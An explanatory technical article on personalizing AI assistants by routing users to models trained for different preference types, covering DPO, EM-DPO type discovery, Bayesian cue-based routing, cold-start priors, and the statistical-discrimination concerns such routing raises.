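# Routing users to preference-typed models as a form of statistical discrimination

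## What does it mean to route users to models by preference type?

Routing by preference type is a way of personalizing an AI assistant. The developer trains several versions of a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT), fits each to people who like a certain kind of answer, and adds a component that sends each user to the version that seems to suit them. The component can follow preferences that users state, but they usually don't state any, so it has to guess from how they write and what they ask about. Whether the guess is a harmless convenience or a form of discrimination depends on what it is based on and how much the versions differ.

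### Tuning a model on comparisons

After its initial training, a language model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers mostly fix this with human feedback. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method. The developer first trains the model to imitate example answers. People then compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such picks, the developer fits a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a single number, called its *reward*. The reward is high if people would probably like the answer and low if they wouldn't. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. A popular shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), adjusts the language model directly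 on the picks without a separate reward model, but it is still based on the same idea of reward.

The usual link between rewards and picks is a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the chance that someone picks the first is

P(first beats second) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 2, the higher-reward answer has about an 88% chance. The formula therefore allows for some disagreement, since people are inconsistent when two answers are close. But it can't represent two groups who are each perfectly consistent and want opposite things.

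Suppose an assistant can answer a question about mortgages in two ways. A *brief* answer gives an expert's conclusion in two sentences, using technical terms. A *guided* answer explains each step and defines its terms. Of 100 people who compare the two, 70 always pick the brief answer and 30 always pick the guided one. A single reward fitted to these picks comes out 0.85 higher for the brief answer, because that is the gap at which the formula gives 70%. Li and colleagues prove in general that a reward learned this way reproduces the vote share. The predicted chance of preferring the brief answer is therefore 70% for every user. That is off by 30 points for people who prefer brief answers and by 70 points for people who prefer guided ones, and the error for the minority grows as the majority grows.

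The final adjustment can make the model favor one answer much more heavily. In the standard solution, the tuned model's odds of writing one answer over the other are its starting odds times e^(gap/β), where β is the weight on the drift penalty. If the model starts at even odds and β is 1, it gives every user brief answers 70% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds become (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1, and the model almost never writes the guided answer.

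Comparisons also don't record how strongly people hold their preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with summaries of three lengths. A third of users strongly favor long summaries, a third strongly favor short ones, and the rest mildly prefer medium. Long and short summaries each have a higher average reward (4/3) than medium ones (1), yet DPO favors medium. *The Sign Estimator*, an ICML paper, similarly reports that the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

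This matters little where people agree. Li and colleagues think a single shared reward may be reasonable for factuality and safety but a bad fit for style. The choice between brief and guided answers at first looks like a matter of style.

### Types, models and cues

Shirali and colleagues handle the disagreement by sorting people into *preference types*, groups of users who would rank possible answers in roughly the same way. Rewards are similar within a type but can differ between types. The mortgage example has two types. Real populations don't divide so cleanly, but Shirali and colleagues group people because learning a separate reward for each person takes more data than anyone has. Even when a system identifies someone's type correctly, it serves them as a typical member of that type.

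A *type-specific model* is a version of the language model trained to satisfy one preference type. Here there are two, a brief model and a guided model. The *router* decides which of them answers. *PersonalizedRouter* (Dai, Feng and You, 2025) describes this job as picking the most suitable model from a pool for a given query, without direct access to the user's profile.

With no profile, the router has to guess a user's type from *cues* in the conversation or account, such as topic, wording, spelling, or time of use. In the mortgage example, the cue is the user asking what "amortization" means. Someone who asks this is more likely than average to want the steps explained, which suggests the guided model. But an accountant who trained in another language may ask the same question and need only the English term. Sending the accountant to the guided model would be *misrouting*, which means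 serving a user with a model fitted to a type that isn't theirs.

Routing users by writing style assumes that people who write alike also like the same answers. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) tests this assumption with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two models. It sorts the 115 users (of 13,383) who had taken part in at least 25 of these contests into three clusters by writing style, to see whether the clusters also differ in which models they prefer.

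Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, deliberately break the link between types of users and the answers they prefer. Their benchmark randomly assigns preferences to each type of simulated user, so enthusiastic writers might want persuasive answers in one run and the opposite in the next. They did this because a model that relies on stereotypes about who likes what can appear personalized without having learned anything about the user.

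### From learning the types to serving an answer

The full sequence runs as follows.

1. **Find the types.** The developer collects comparisons, keeps track of who made which, and looks for people whose picks hang together. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, do this with no group labels at all. Their algorithm gives each person a probability of belonging to each type.
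2. **Train a model for each type.** The same picks serve again, weighted by those probabilities, so the brief model learns mostly from people who seem to like brief answers.
3. **Guess the new user's type.** The new user has compared nothing, so the router has only cues.
4. **Serve that model.** The user sees one answer and normally has no idea what the other model would have written.
5. **Learn from the response.** The user rates the answer, asks a follow-up or leaves, and the system revises its guess about this user, and perhaps its general rule about what the cue means.

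The idea predates today's chatbots. *Discovering User Groups for Natural Language Generation* (2018) describes a system that describes objects so that a listener can identify them. One group of users might easily understand "the green button", while another does better with "the button next to the lamp". The system discovers such groups during training. It then estimates which group a new user belongs to from their responses to earlier descriptions, and the estimate improves as the dialogue goes on.

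Chidambaram and colleagues assume that developers assign prompts at random during training, so a prompt carries no information about the type of the person judging the answers. In actual use, people choose their own questions, so topic and wording become useful cues to their type. This also means that mistakes won't be spread evenly, because people who share a misleading cue will tend to be misrouted in the same way.

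The last step is less reliable than it sounds, because a user may like a guided answer for its quality rather than its fit with their preferences. Spohn and colleagues found this problem with AI judges, which are language models that rate answers in place of people. When they told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user, the judge scored the result 1.78 for personalization, against 0.81 for a generic answer. Human raters could plausibly confuse quality with fit in the same way.

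Published laboratory work covers parts of this sequence. Chidambaram and colleagues find the types and train the models, but instead of routing users of unknown type, they merge the models into one, chosen to minimize the loss of the worst-served type. Dai and colleagues guess a user's preferences and pick a model to match, but they pick from existing general-purpose models and test mostly on simulated users. The closest system in public use is probably ChatGPT's age prediction, which sorts accounts by estimated age rather than preference.

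### Settings, single models and routing by difficulty

The simplest alternative is to let users choose from a menu, with options such as "brief" and "guided", so the system doesn't have to guess anything about them. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) takes a similar approach. The user can state a direction, such as wanting a cheaper model, and the system marks each available model as acceptable or not before picking one. The system still has to interpret the request, but the request comes from the person affected by the choice.

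A developer can also adapt a single model. Li and colleagues attach a small user model to one language model and feed in a learned code for each user. New users get a generic code that captures what people have in common, so the system doesn't guess how they differ before it has data about them. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trains one model to behave differently according to a code inferred from a few of the user's choices, and contrasts this with changing only the prompt. Spohn and colleagues use "routing" for a method closer to changing the prompt, in which a classifier predicts a style from the user's past messages and the system adds a matching instruction such as "be persuasive".

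Users may find it hard to tell a guided model from a single model with a hidden instruction to explain everything. Most of the objections to guessing someone's type apply to both. Separate models have an additional problem because training them separately can change more than the trait the developer had in mind.

Companies that route users at scale have done so by cost or difficulty, which is easy to confuse with routing by preference type. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the GPT-5 router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit intent, such as a user writing "think hard about this". These signals describe the request rather than a type of person. The router also learned from people's behavior, including when they switched models and how often they preferred a response, but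 its task was to choose a model that suited the question.

Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model, and that many blamed the router for its poor debut. That December, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Those users could still pick a reasoning model by hand, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI is removing the automatic model selection system in ChatGPT*. Automatic selection has since returned in OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, which choose a model for each job and can switch partway through, according to *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (Sood, 2026).

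If a router wrongly classifies a mortgage calculation as hard, the mistake affects only that question, because it judges the next message separately. A guess about the user's type carries over to later questions, so the accountant who asked for one definition may get step-by-step explanations of tax law a week later. The two kinds of routing can overlap, since a router that looks only at the task can still change the tone. Sood reports that an OpenAI employee described one of the Dots models as faster and more pleasant in personality.

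### What can differ between the versions

Mismatches in tone and length are mild, since a misrouted user who gets a chattier or longer answer than they wanted can usually say so. Differences in content are harder to spot because the user doesn't know what is missing. A two-sentence answer on whether to fix a mortgage rate may leave out the early repayment charge, and a patient explanation of the basics may omit the clause that an expert would have raised first.

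The models can also differ in factual accuracy, even if no one intends it. Each model is trained on the approval of one type of user, so a type with fewer users provides less training data. If people who like guided answers tend to approve of simple, confident explanations, training could push the guided model toward giving such explanations even when they are wrong. To check for such problems, Spohn and colleagues test their personalized systems on general knowledge, truthfulness and age bias as well as style. Shirali and colleagues note that one model for everyone may be preferable where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

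Models fitted to different preference types may also refuse different requests. A brief model fitted to experts might answer a question about maximum drug doses that a guided model declines. Companies already test refusals separately for at least one group of users, though that group is defined by age. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on safe completions for users under 18. A wrong guess about a user's type is a minor annoyance if it affects only tone, but it withholds something of value if it leads to less accurate answers or more refusals.

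Statistical discrimination means treating an individual according to the average of a group because information about the individual is incomplete. The label might apply here because the accountant gets the guided model based on what other people who ask for definitions tend to like.

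## Why train separate models, and how are the types found?

The accountant can end up with the wrong model only because the developer trained more than one. One reason to train several is that a single reward loses information about what people want. In the mortgage example, with two answers, a single reward still reproduced the 70–30 vote. With three answers, it may fail to reproduce the vote.

### What a single reward loses

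The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the gap between two rewards. In the usual notation,

P(first beats second) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

This means that for any three answers A, B and C, two products must be equal. The first is the chance that A beats B, times the chance that B beats C, times the chance that C beats A. The second is the same product with each comparison reversed. Shirali and colleagues prove that a mix of two types can break this equality. In their example, half the population gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the other half gives them 1, 2 and 4. The products are 0.0478 and 0.0491, so no single set of rewards fits the population's choices exactly. The mismatch is small, but it arises even though both types rank the answers the same way and differ only in how much they like C.

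When the formula can't fit the picks, training produces a compromise ranking that matches an old voting rule, the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. Shirali and colleagues show that, with enough data, DPO boosts answers in order of their Borda scores, not their average rewards. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that reward models rank answers in the same order. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate, which is its Borda score. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so answers with higher Borda scores get higher rewards. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate reward for every answer, so a real reward model only approximates the rule.

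The example with three summary lengths shows what this does to strong preferences. The three types are equally common and have these rewards:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mildly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

When choosing between medium and long summaries, people who want long ones pick long 95% of the time, because their gap is 3. The other two types have a gap of 1 and pick medium 73% of the time. Averaged over the three types, medium gets 50.3% of the picks. It beats short by the same margin, while short and long tie, so medium has the highest Borda score. Tripling the gap from 1 to 3 raises the pick rate only from 73% to 95%, so two types with mild preferences can outweigh one with a strong preference.

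The DPO model is far from the right answer, even though it favors medium summaries over long ones by only 0.6 points. With even starting odds and a drift weight β of 0.1, a model tuned to the average reward would write long summaries about 28 times as often as medium ones.

Borda scores also depend on which alternatives the developer includes. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising a third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even though no one's preferences change. They also found that changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, and in 136 it changed the top choice.

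Some of this loss comes from the training method, so a better method could recover it without separate models. *Distortion of AI Alignment*, by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, compares the best average utility any model could achieve with what each method achieves in the worst case. The shortfall of the standard methods is at least about twice that of Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to do at least as well as any rival in head-to-head comparisons. With the drift penalty included, the standard methods can do far worse.

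But no method can make one summary suit everyone. In the example, the best single model gets an average reward of 1.33, while the average would be 3 if everyone got the length they like best. That difference is the reason to train separate models, but the benefit depends on identifying each person's type correctly. If someone who wants a long summary gets a short one, the reward is 0, compared with 1 for the compromise summary.

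### Sorting people and training models together

To train a model for each type, the developer has to know who belongs to which type, but sorting people requires a model of what each type likes. Chidambaram and colleagues' algorithm, EM-DPO, gets around this by alternating between sorting people and training the models. This is a standard statistical technique called expectation–maximization, or EM. According to *Latent Preference Bandits* (2025), statisticians have used it since at least 1999 to fit Bradley–Terry models of choice to hidden groups of choosers. EM-DPO applies it to whole language models.

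It relies on the way DPO reads a reward off a language model:

implied reward = β × log(tuned model's probability of the answer / starting model's probability)

An answer has a high implied reward if tuning made the model more likely to write it. DPO puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the model until the predicted picks match the real ones. For example, if β is 1 and the brief model is twice as likely as the starting model to write the brief mortgage answer and half as likely to write the guided one, the implied odds are 4 to 1 in favor of the brief answer. The brief model therefore predicts that its users will pick the brief answer 80% of the time. In this example, the guided model has the reverse ratios, so it predicts that its users will pick the guided answer 80% of the time.

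EM-DPO starts with K copies of the starting model, one per type, and gives each type an equal share of the population. Because identical copies fit any given person equally well, the algorithm also needs a rough initial sorting of people, which Chidambaram and colleagues get from a standard clustering method. The algorithm then repeats two steps.

The E-step works out how likely each person is to belong to each type:

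P(person i is type k) = share of k × fit of k to i / sum of (share × fit) over all types

The fit is the product of the probabilities that model k gives to person i's actual choices. Suppose the current shares are 70% brief and 30% guided, and the probability of picking a guided answer is 0.8 under the guided model and 0.2 under the brief model. Someone who picks one guided answer has a 63% chance of being a guided type (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, against 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14). Someone who picks three out of three has a 96% chance.

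The M-step sets each type's new share to the average of its probabilities across everyone in the data. It then retrains each model with DPO, weighting every person's choices by the probability that the person belongs to that model's type. The choices of the person with three guided picks have a weight of 0.96 in training the guided model and 0.04 in training the brief one. The better models allow sharper sorting in the next round. Chidambaram and colleagues ran five rounds in their experiments. The output is K tuned models and a table of type probabilities for the people in the training data.

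The developer chooses the number of types, K, by trying several values and comparing the results on people set aside for the purpose. Chidambaram and colleagues settled on four for both of their datasets, although they had built one of them from three personalities. K is therefore a choice about fit and memory use, which grows in proportion to K, rather than a count of the kinds of people that exist. Chidambaram and colleagues accept that real preferences probably lie on a spectrum. They also warn that EM is sensitive to the first sorting and can get stuck at a poor solution. Shirali and colleagues similarly object that EM is complicated and comes without guarantees.

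### Two options or three

The E-step works well for people who have made many choices, but if each person makes only one, there may be no basis for sorting them into types. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this for linear rewards, where a person's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance, informativeness and style, and people differ only in their weights.

If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite set, the two halves see equal and opposite gaps between any two answers. Since σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, every comparison splits 50–50 overall. A population of indifferent people choosing at random would produce the same splits. So even with a million people making one comparison each, the developer can't tell whether it needs two models, as in the first case, or only one, as in the second.

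Offering a third option can distinguish people with opposite preferences from people who choose at random. Suppose answers differ only in detail, with brief, medium and guided answers scoring −1, 0 and 1. Half the people have a weight of 3 on detail and half have a weight of −3. Choices between any two answers still split 50–50 overall. But when people choose from all three, the medium answer gets about 5% of the choices, because each half prefers an answer at one end. If everyone chose at random, it would get a third.

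Fox and colleagues proved the general result in 2012 for econometric models of consumer choice. If people choose one option from at least three, a developer with unlimited users can recover the full distribution of weights in the population. The theorem requires enough variety in the answers' features, a distribution without extremely heavy tails, and weights that are independent of the prompts and answers people see. Whether it extends beyond linear rewards is an open question.

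The paper's subtitle calls three-way preferences a necessity, which is a bit strong. In a similar linear setting, *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves that two pairwise comparisons per person are enough to recover the distribution, as is one comparison if people also grade how strongly they feel. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) reaches a conclusion closer to Chidambaram and colleagues'. It shows that when utilities follow a normal distribution, choices among three answers can reveal which ones tend to appeal to the same people, while pairwise choices can't. All of these results rule out relying on single anonymous choices between two answers, the cheapest data to collect.

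Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, reach the same conclusion without assuming linear rewards. A 50–50 vote could come from two settled camps, from people who waver, or from people with no preference who had to pick something. They propose asking some people the same question twice. With two settled camps, two random people disagree half the time, but nobody contradicts themselves. If everyone is wavering, people contradict themselves as often as they disagree with others. Offering a "no preference" button identifies the people who don't care. A developer who skips these checks could train separate models for types that are only noise.

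Public data has few votes per user by this standard. An early dataset from LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, according to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026).

A router also needs more than the recovered distribution. A developer can learn from it that, say, 30% of people want guided answers, but not which people, and one choice among three is still weak evidence about the person who made it.

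### How well the separate models did

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on simulated people, using a model with 7 billion parameters. In the first test, each simulated person came from Britain (15%), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) or Pakistan (35%) and answered 32 questions in line with that country's results in real opinion polls. The algorithm had no access to people's countries. The table shows how often each method ranked a person's chosen answer above the rejected one.

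| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One DPO model for everyone | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| Separate models, true countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

Accuracy rose about three points for Britain, the smallest group, and one point for Pakistan, but fell slightly for the other two countries, so the average barely changed. EM-DPO did better on reward margins, which measure how strongly a model favors the chosen answer over the rejected one. For Pakistan the margin was 1.62, against 1.19 for the single model. A larger margin with about the same accuracy means that the model is more confident, which users may not notice. Even knowing the true countries improved accuracy only modestly, so separate models may not help this population much.

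The second test was deliberately harder. Simulated people chose phrases that suited their personality, such as "act wild and crazy". Two of the three personalities were exact opposites, each shared by 30% of the people, and each person made only one choice.

| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
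| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, true personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

With two options per choice, accuracy for the opposed personalities stayed close to chance, as the theory predicts. Adding a third option raised it to 58%, though some of that gain may come from the extra information in a three-way choice. Accuracy was still well below the 76% or 77% possible with known types, so data that can identify the types in principle may do so poorly in practice. For the third personality, the single model did better than every method that had to infer the types.

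Both tables also overstate how well the separate models would perform in practice, because Chidambaram and colleagues scored each group on whichever of the K models suited it best. This assumes a router that never sends a whole group to the wrong model. Any mistakes in guessing a new user's type would lower these figures.

### Merging the models back into one

Chidambaram and colleagues avoid using a router by merging the K models under a rule called min-max regret. A type's regret is the reward it would get from its own model minus the reward it gets from the merged model. They choose the merged model that minimizes the largest regret of any type, with the usual penalty for drift.

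The method starts with equal weights on the types and trains a model on the weighted data. It then measures each type's regret, raises the weight of the types with the most regret, and trains again. On the polling data, the worst-off group's regret was 1.73, against 3.18 for an ordinary DPO model. On the personality data, the improvement was smaller, from 4.14 to 3.44. These regrets are calculated from the rewards implied by EM-DPO's own models, so their accuracy depends on how well EM-DPO sorted people into types.

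Shirali and colleagues also want a single model when types are unknown, but they would maximize the average reward. Suppose 70% of people value a brief answer at 1 and a guided one at 0, and the other 30% have the reverse values. If we ignore the drift penalty, a model that maximizes the average reward always writes brief answers, for an average of 0.7. Under min-max regret, the model writes each kind half the time, so both types have a regret of 0.5 and the average reward falls to 0.5. It would do the same if only 1% of people wanted guided answers, because min-max regret ignores the size of the types. That protects small minorities, but it also gives full weight to a small type that the algorithm has found by mistake.

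Shirali and colleagues give a mathematical argument for averaging the types' rewards. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding 10 to all of one type's rewards would leave every choice unchanged. A rule that maximizes the reward of the worst-off type could then give a different result from the same comparisons. They prove that, among rules that score each answer using only the types' rewards for that answer, only weighted sums avoid this problem.

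This is a good argument against maximizing the lowest reward. It doesn't seem to apply to min-max regret, because regret is a difference between two rewards and the added 10 cancels out. The choice between average reward and min-max regret is therefore mostly about fairness, and Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question. They allow that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Both rules also compare rewards across people, which is a weakness because the Bradley–Terry formula infers strong preferences from consistent picks, so someone who is merely decisive appears to care a lot.

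Training a single model to maximize the average reward still requires knowing who belongs to which type. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the average-reward ranking from anonymous comparisons. Their exact version of DPO needs a label from every type on every pair of answers, and learns only from the pairs on which all the types agree. They prove that, with more than three types, any exact method of this kind must discard the pairs on which the types disagree. For practical use, they suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, and using the result to relabel the data.

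### Who chooses the question

EM-DPO's sorting relies on the assumption that prompts are unrelated to type. The full E-step formula has another factor, the probability that type k would have asked the questions person i asked. Under this assumption, the factor is the same for every type, so it cancels out.

That is reasonable for prompts assigned at random but doubtful for data from real use. In Aiyer and Shao's model, for instance, each user has a separate distribution over tasks.

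The error can be large. Suppose guided types ask what "amortization" means three times as often as brief types. After one guided pick on that question, the chance that the user is a guided type should be 84%, but EM-DPO would estimate 63%. It would overestimate that chance on questions that brief types ask more often.

Training also suffers. If experts ask most of the questions about early repayment charges, the guided model gets little practice at explaining them and may give a poor answer to a novice who asks. The identification theorem also requires that the answers people see are unrelated to their type. A live system breaks that condition once it starts routing, because it shows different answers to people it has sorted into different types.

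Randomly assigning prompts avoids these problems, but the resulting data contains no information about what each type tends to ask, so a router can't learn from it that a question about amortization suggests a guided type. Logs of real conversations contain that information, but they violate the assumption that EM-DPO uses to find the types. A developer would probably need two datasets, one with assigned prompts to find the types and another to train the router, in which people whose types are already known ask their own questions.

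## How does a router guess a new user's type?

Once a developer has records of people whose types it knows, it can count how often each type shows a given cue. It can then use Bayes' rule, a standard formula of probability, to turn those counts into a guess about a new user's type.

### Updating on a cue

With two types, the rule is

P(guided, given the cue) = P(guided) × P(cue if guided) / [P(guided) × P(cue if guided) + P(brief) × P(cue if brief)]

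P(guided) is the *prior*, the probability that the user is a guided type before the router takes the cue into account. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability afterwards. EM-DPO's E-step has the same form, with choices in place of cues.

Suppose 40% of a service's users want the guided model and the rest want the brief one. Half of the guided types ask for a definition in their first message, and 20% of the brief types do. Out of 1,000 new users, 200 guided types and 120 brief types will then ask for a definition, so a user who asks has a 62.5% chance of being a guided type (200 of 320). Of the 680 who don't ask, 200 are guided types, so not asking lowers the probability from 40% to 29%.

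The posterior after each message becomes the prior for the next, so a second cue raises the probability from 62.5% to about 81%. The odds start at 2 to 3, and the router multiplies them by 2.5 (0.5/0.2) for each message with a cue and by 0.625 (0.5/0.8) for each message without one.

The multiplication is correct only if the cues are independent within each type. The accountant from the mortgage example will probably need many English terms defined, so a second request for a definition adds little evidence to the first. A router that treats the requests as independent will assign a higher probability to the wrong type with each term the accountant asks about.

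Counting works for simple cues but not for whole sentences, because few people write the same sentence. The conversational recommender in *Where and What* (2026) instead uses a language model to simulate the user. It estimates how likely someone who wanted a particular item would be to say what this user said, then applies Bayes' rule to rank the items.

A developer can also train a classifier to estimate the probability directly from a message. The classifier then uses the mix of types in its training data as its prior. If that data had equal numbers of guided and brief types, the classifier would give 71% after one cue instead of 62.5%. If only 10% of real users wanted guided answers, the correct probability would be 22%.

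### Choosing a model

The simplest rule is to pick the most likely type. In the example, users who show the cue get the guided model and the rest get the brief one. This gives 68% of users the right model after one message, compared with 60% if everyone got the brief model. It gives the wrong model to half of the guided types but only a fifth of the brief types.

That rule treats both errors as equally bad. To weigh their costs, the router should choose the guided model when

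P(guided) > cost to a brief type of a guided answer / sum of the costs of the two errors

Suppose a novice loses 3 units of value from a brief answer, because they can't follow it, and an expert loses 1 unit from a guided answer, because they have to skim. The router should then choose the guided model when the probability that a user is a novice exceeds 25%, down from 50%. Even users who show no cue have a 29% probability, so everyone gets the guided model. More people now get the wrong model (60%, up from 32%), but the total loss per 1,000 users falls from 720 units to 600. One message gives too little evidence to justify personalizing, but after two messages without a cue, the probability falls to 21% and the brief model becomes worth using.

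Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) provide real figures for such a calculation in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*. They trained one version of a tutor to explain and another to ask questions, then tested both on simulated students with hidden preferences. The table shows the share of student replies that raised no objection.

| Tutor | Students who want explanations | Students who want questions |
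| --- | --- | --- |
| Explains | 81.9% | 68.3% |
| Asks questions | 62.3% | 84.1% |
| Original model | 77.8% | 73.5% |

When misrouted, the first group loses about 20 points and the second about 16. The original model is a decent compromise for both. On these figures, the questioning tutor is the best choice only if the student is at least 59% likely to want questions, and the explaining tutor only if the student is at least 56% likely to want explanations. Otherwise, the original model does best. In a separate test on single requests, Shen and colleagues' router falls back on the original model when no preference scores above 50%.

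A third rule blends the models in proportion to the probabilities. This is better than picking one model only if people value a compromise at more than the average of the two extremes. In the earlier example with three summary lengths, someone equally likely to want long or short would get an average reward of 2 from either extreme and only 1 from a medium summary. Blending would be better if both types rated medium summaries at 3. Choosing a model at random in the same proportions would give users with a 62.5% chance of being guided types the right model only 53% of the time, compared with 62.5% if they always got the guided model.

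Experimental results differ on how much the choice of rule matters. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) had language models predict film ratings, either from a user's likeliest taste type or from an average over all the types. The prediction error differed by at most about 0.05 stars. But *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (Lebedeva, Mukherjee et al., 2026) found large differences in a simulation with two hidden groups of users who had opposite tastes. A new user's known attributes gave a 65% chance that they belonged to one of the groups. Every method below also learned from the user's own responses, and the figures are average rewards per recommended item.

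| Starting point | Early sessions | All sessions | All sessions, minority group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likeliest group, never revised | 0.592 | 0.609 | 0.506 |
| Blend of groups, never revised | 0.579 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Blend of groups, revised with feedback | 0.622 | 0.669 | 0.653 |
| No information about groups | 0.576 | 0.639 | 0.638 |

Picking the most likely group beat the fixed blend at first because it was right for most people, but it served the minority badly over the full run. The minority would have been better off with no group information than with either method that never revised that information.

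### Why the prior dominates at cold start

A *cold start* is when a system must serve a new user about whom it has little or no data. Before the first cue, the posterior equals the prior. A lopsided prior can still decide the outcome after a few cues, so users of rare types have to supply the most evidence. If 10% of users want guided answers, one cue that a user is among them raises the probability to 22%, a second raises it to 41%, and a third takes it past 50%. Until the third cue, a router that picks the most likely type gives these users the brief model, as it would with no cues.

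Many conversations end too soon for a router to learn the user's type. According to *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT logs, average about 2.5 turns. Only 41% go beyond one turn, and 3.7% exceed ten.

A developer can improve the prior by learning it from earlier users. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) tested this on simulated students in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*. Each student asked 24 questions and chose between two answers to each one, written in different teaching styles. With a prior learned from earlier students, the system closed 44–48% of the gap between random teaching styles and the best possible ones, compared with 27–30% when it learned about each student from scratch.

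A bad prior can be worse than none, though. On one of the three test groups, two rival methods that assumed students cluster around a single average closed only 23% of the gap, while starting without a prior closed 30%. Puech and colleagues' system therefore uses its learned prior only as long as that prior predicts earlier students' choices better than using no prior does.

### Priors built from personal attributes

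A router can use attributes such as age or occupation to give different users different priors. Lebedeva and colleagues' method, CohortMix-TS, starts each new user with the mix of hidden groups found among earlier users with the same attributes. They tested it in simulations based on two years of data from a university quiz app, where the aim was to choose questions that people would answer correctly. Starting students with the mix for their faculty, rather than the same mix for everyone, raised the early success rate from 58.4% to 59.7%.

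They also ran a 25-day trial with 713 registered users, comparing the whole system with random questions. In the main comparison, which included only 52 people, the change in users' accuracy over time was 6 points better with the system. Among all 96 people with complete data, the difference was 3 points and not statistically significant.

In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) measured separately how much it helps to know a person's attributes and how much it helps to know what kind of choice they face. They asked a language model for a new user's likely trade-offs, such as how much the person would pay to save an hour of travel, and converted the answers into a prior. The table shows how often each prior correctly predicted the choices of 100 real people per dataset before the system had seen any of their choices.

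| Choice | Uninformed prior | Knowledge of the task | Task and personal attributes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% |
| London trips | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% |
| Cars, US | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% |
| Electric or gasoline car | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% |
| Beer | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% |

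With attributes included, accuracy is 5 to 40 percentage points higher than with an uninformed prior. Most of this gain comes from knowledge of the task, which adds about 16 points on average, while personal attributes add less than 3. The uninformed prior did worse than random guessing on both travel datasets, which inflates the gains there. Attributes raised accuracy on three datasets and lowered it on four, although some of the smaller differences may be noise.

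The kind of attribute seems to matter. The largest improvement was for London trips, where the attributes included whether people had a driving licence and a car. For credit cards, the only attributes were age, gender and income, and adding them lowered accuracy by 3 points. Developers should probably infer what they can from the task before using personal attributes, especially since these can raise concerns about discrimination.

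The advantage also fades quickly. On three of the seven datasets, the uninformed prior caught up in accuracy after a single observed choice.

### Accuracy early and late

In the worked example, the router knows the exact probabilities and the cues are independent. Even so, picking the likeliest type improves slowly.

| Messages seen | All users served correctly | Guided types | Brief types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
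| 0 | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 68% | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 74% | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 77% | 81% | 74% |
| 10 | 86% | 83% | 88% |
| 20 | 93% | 87% | 97% |

The balance between the two groups shifts because the number of cues needed to choose the guided model rises in whole steps. That number is two for three messages and still two for five.

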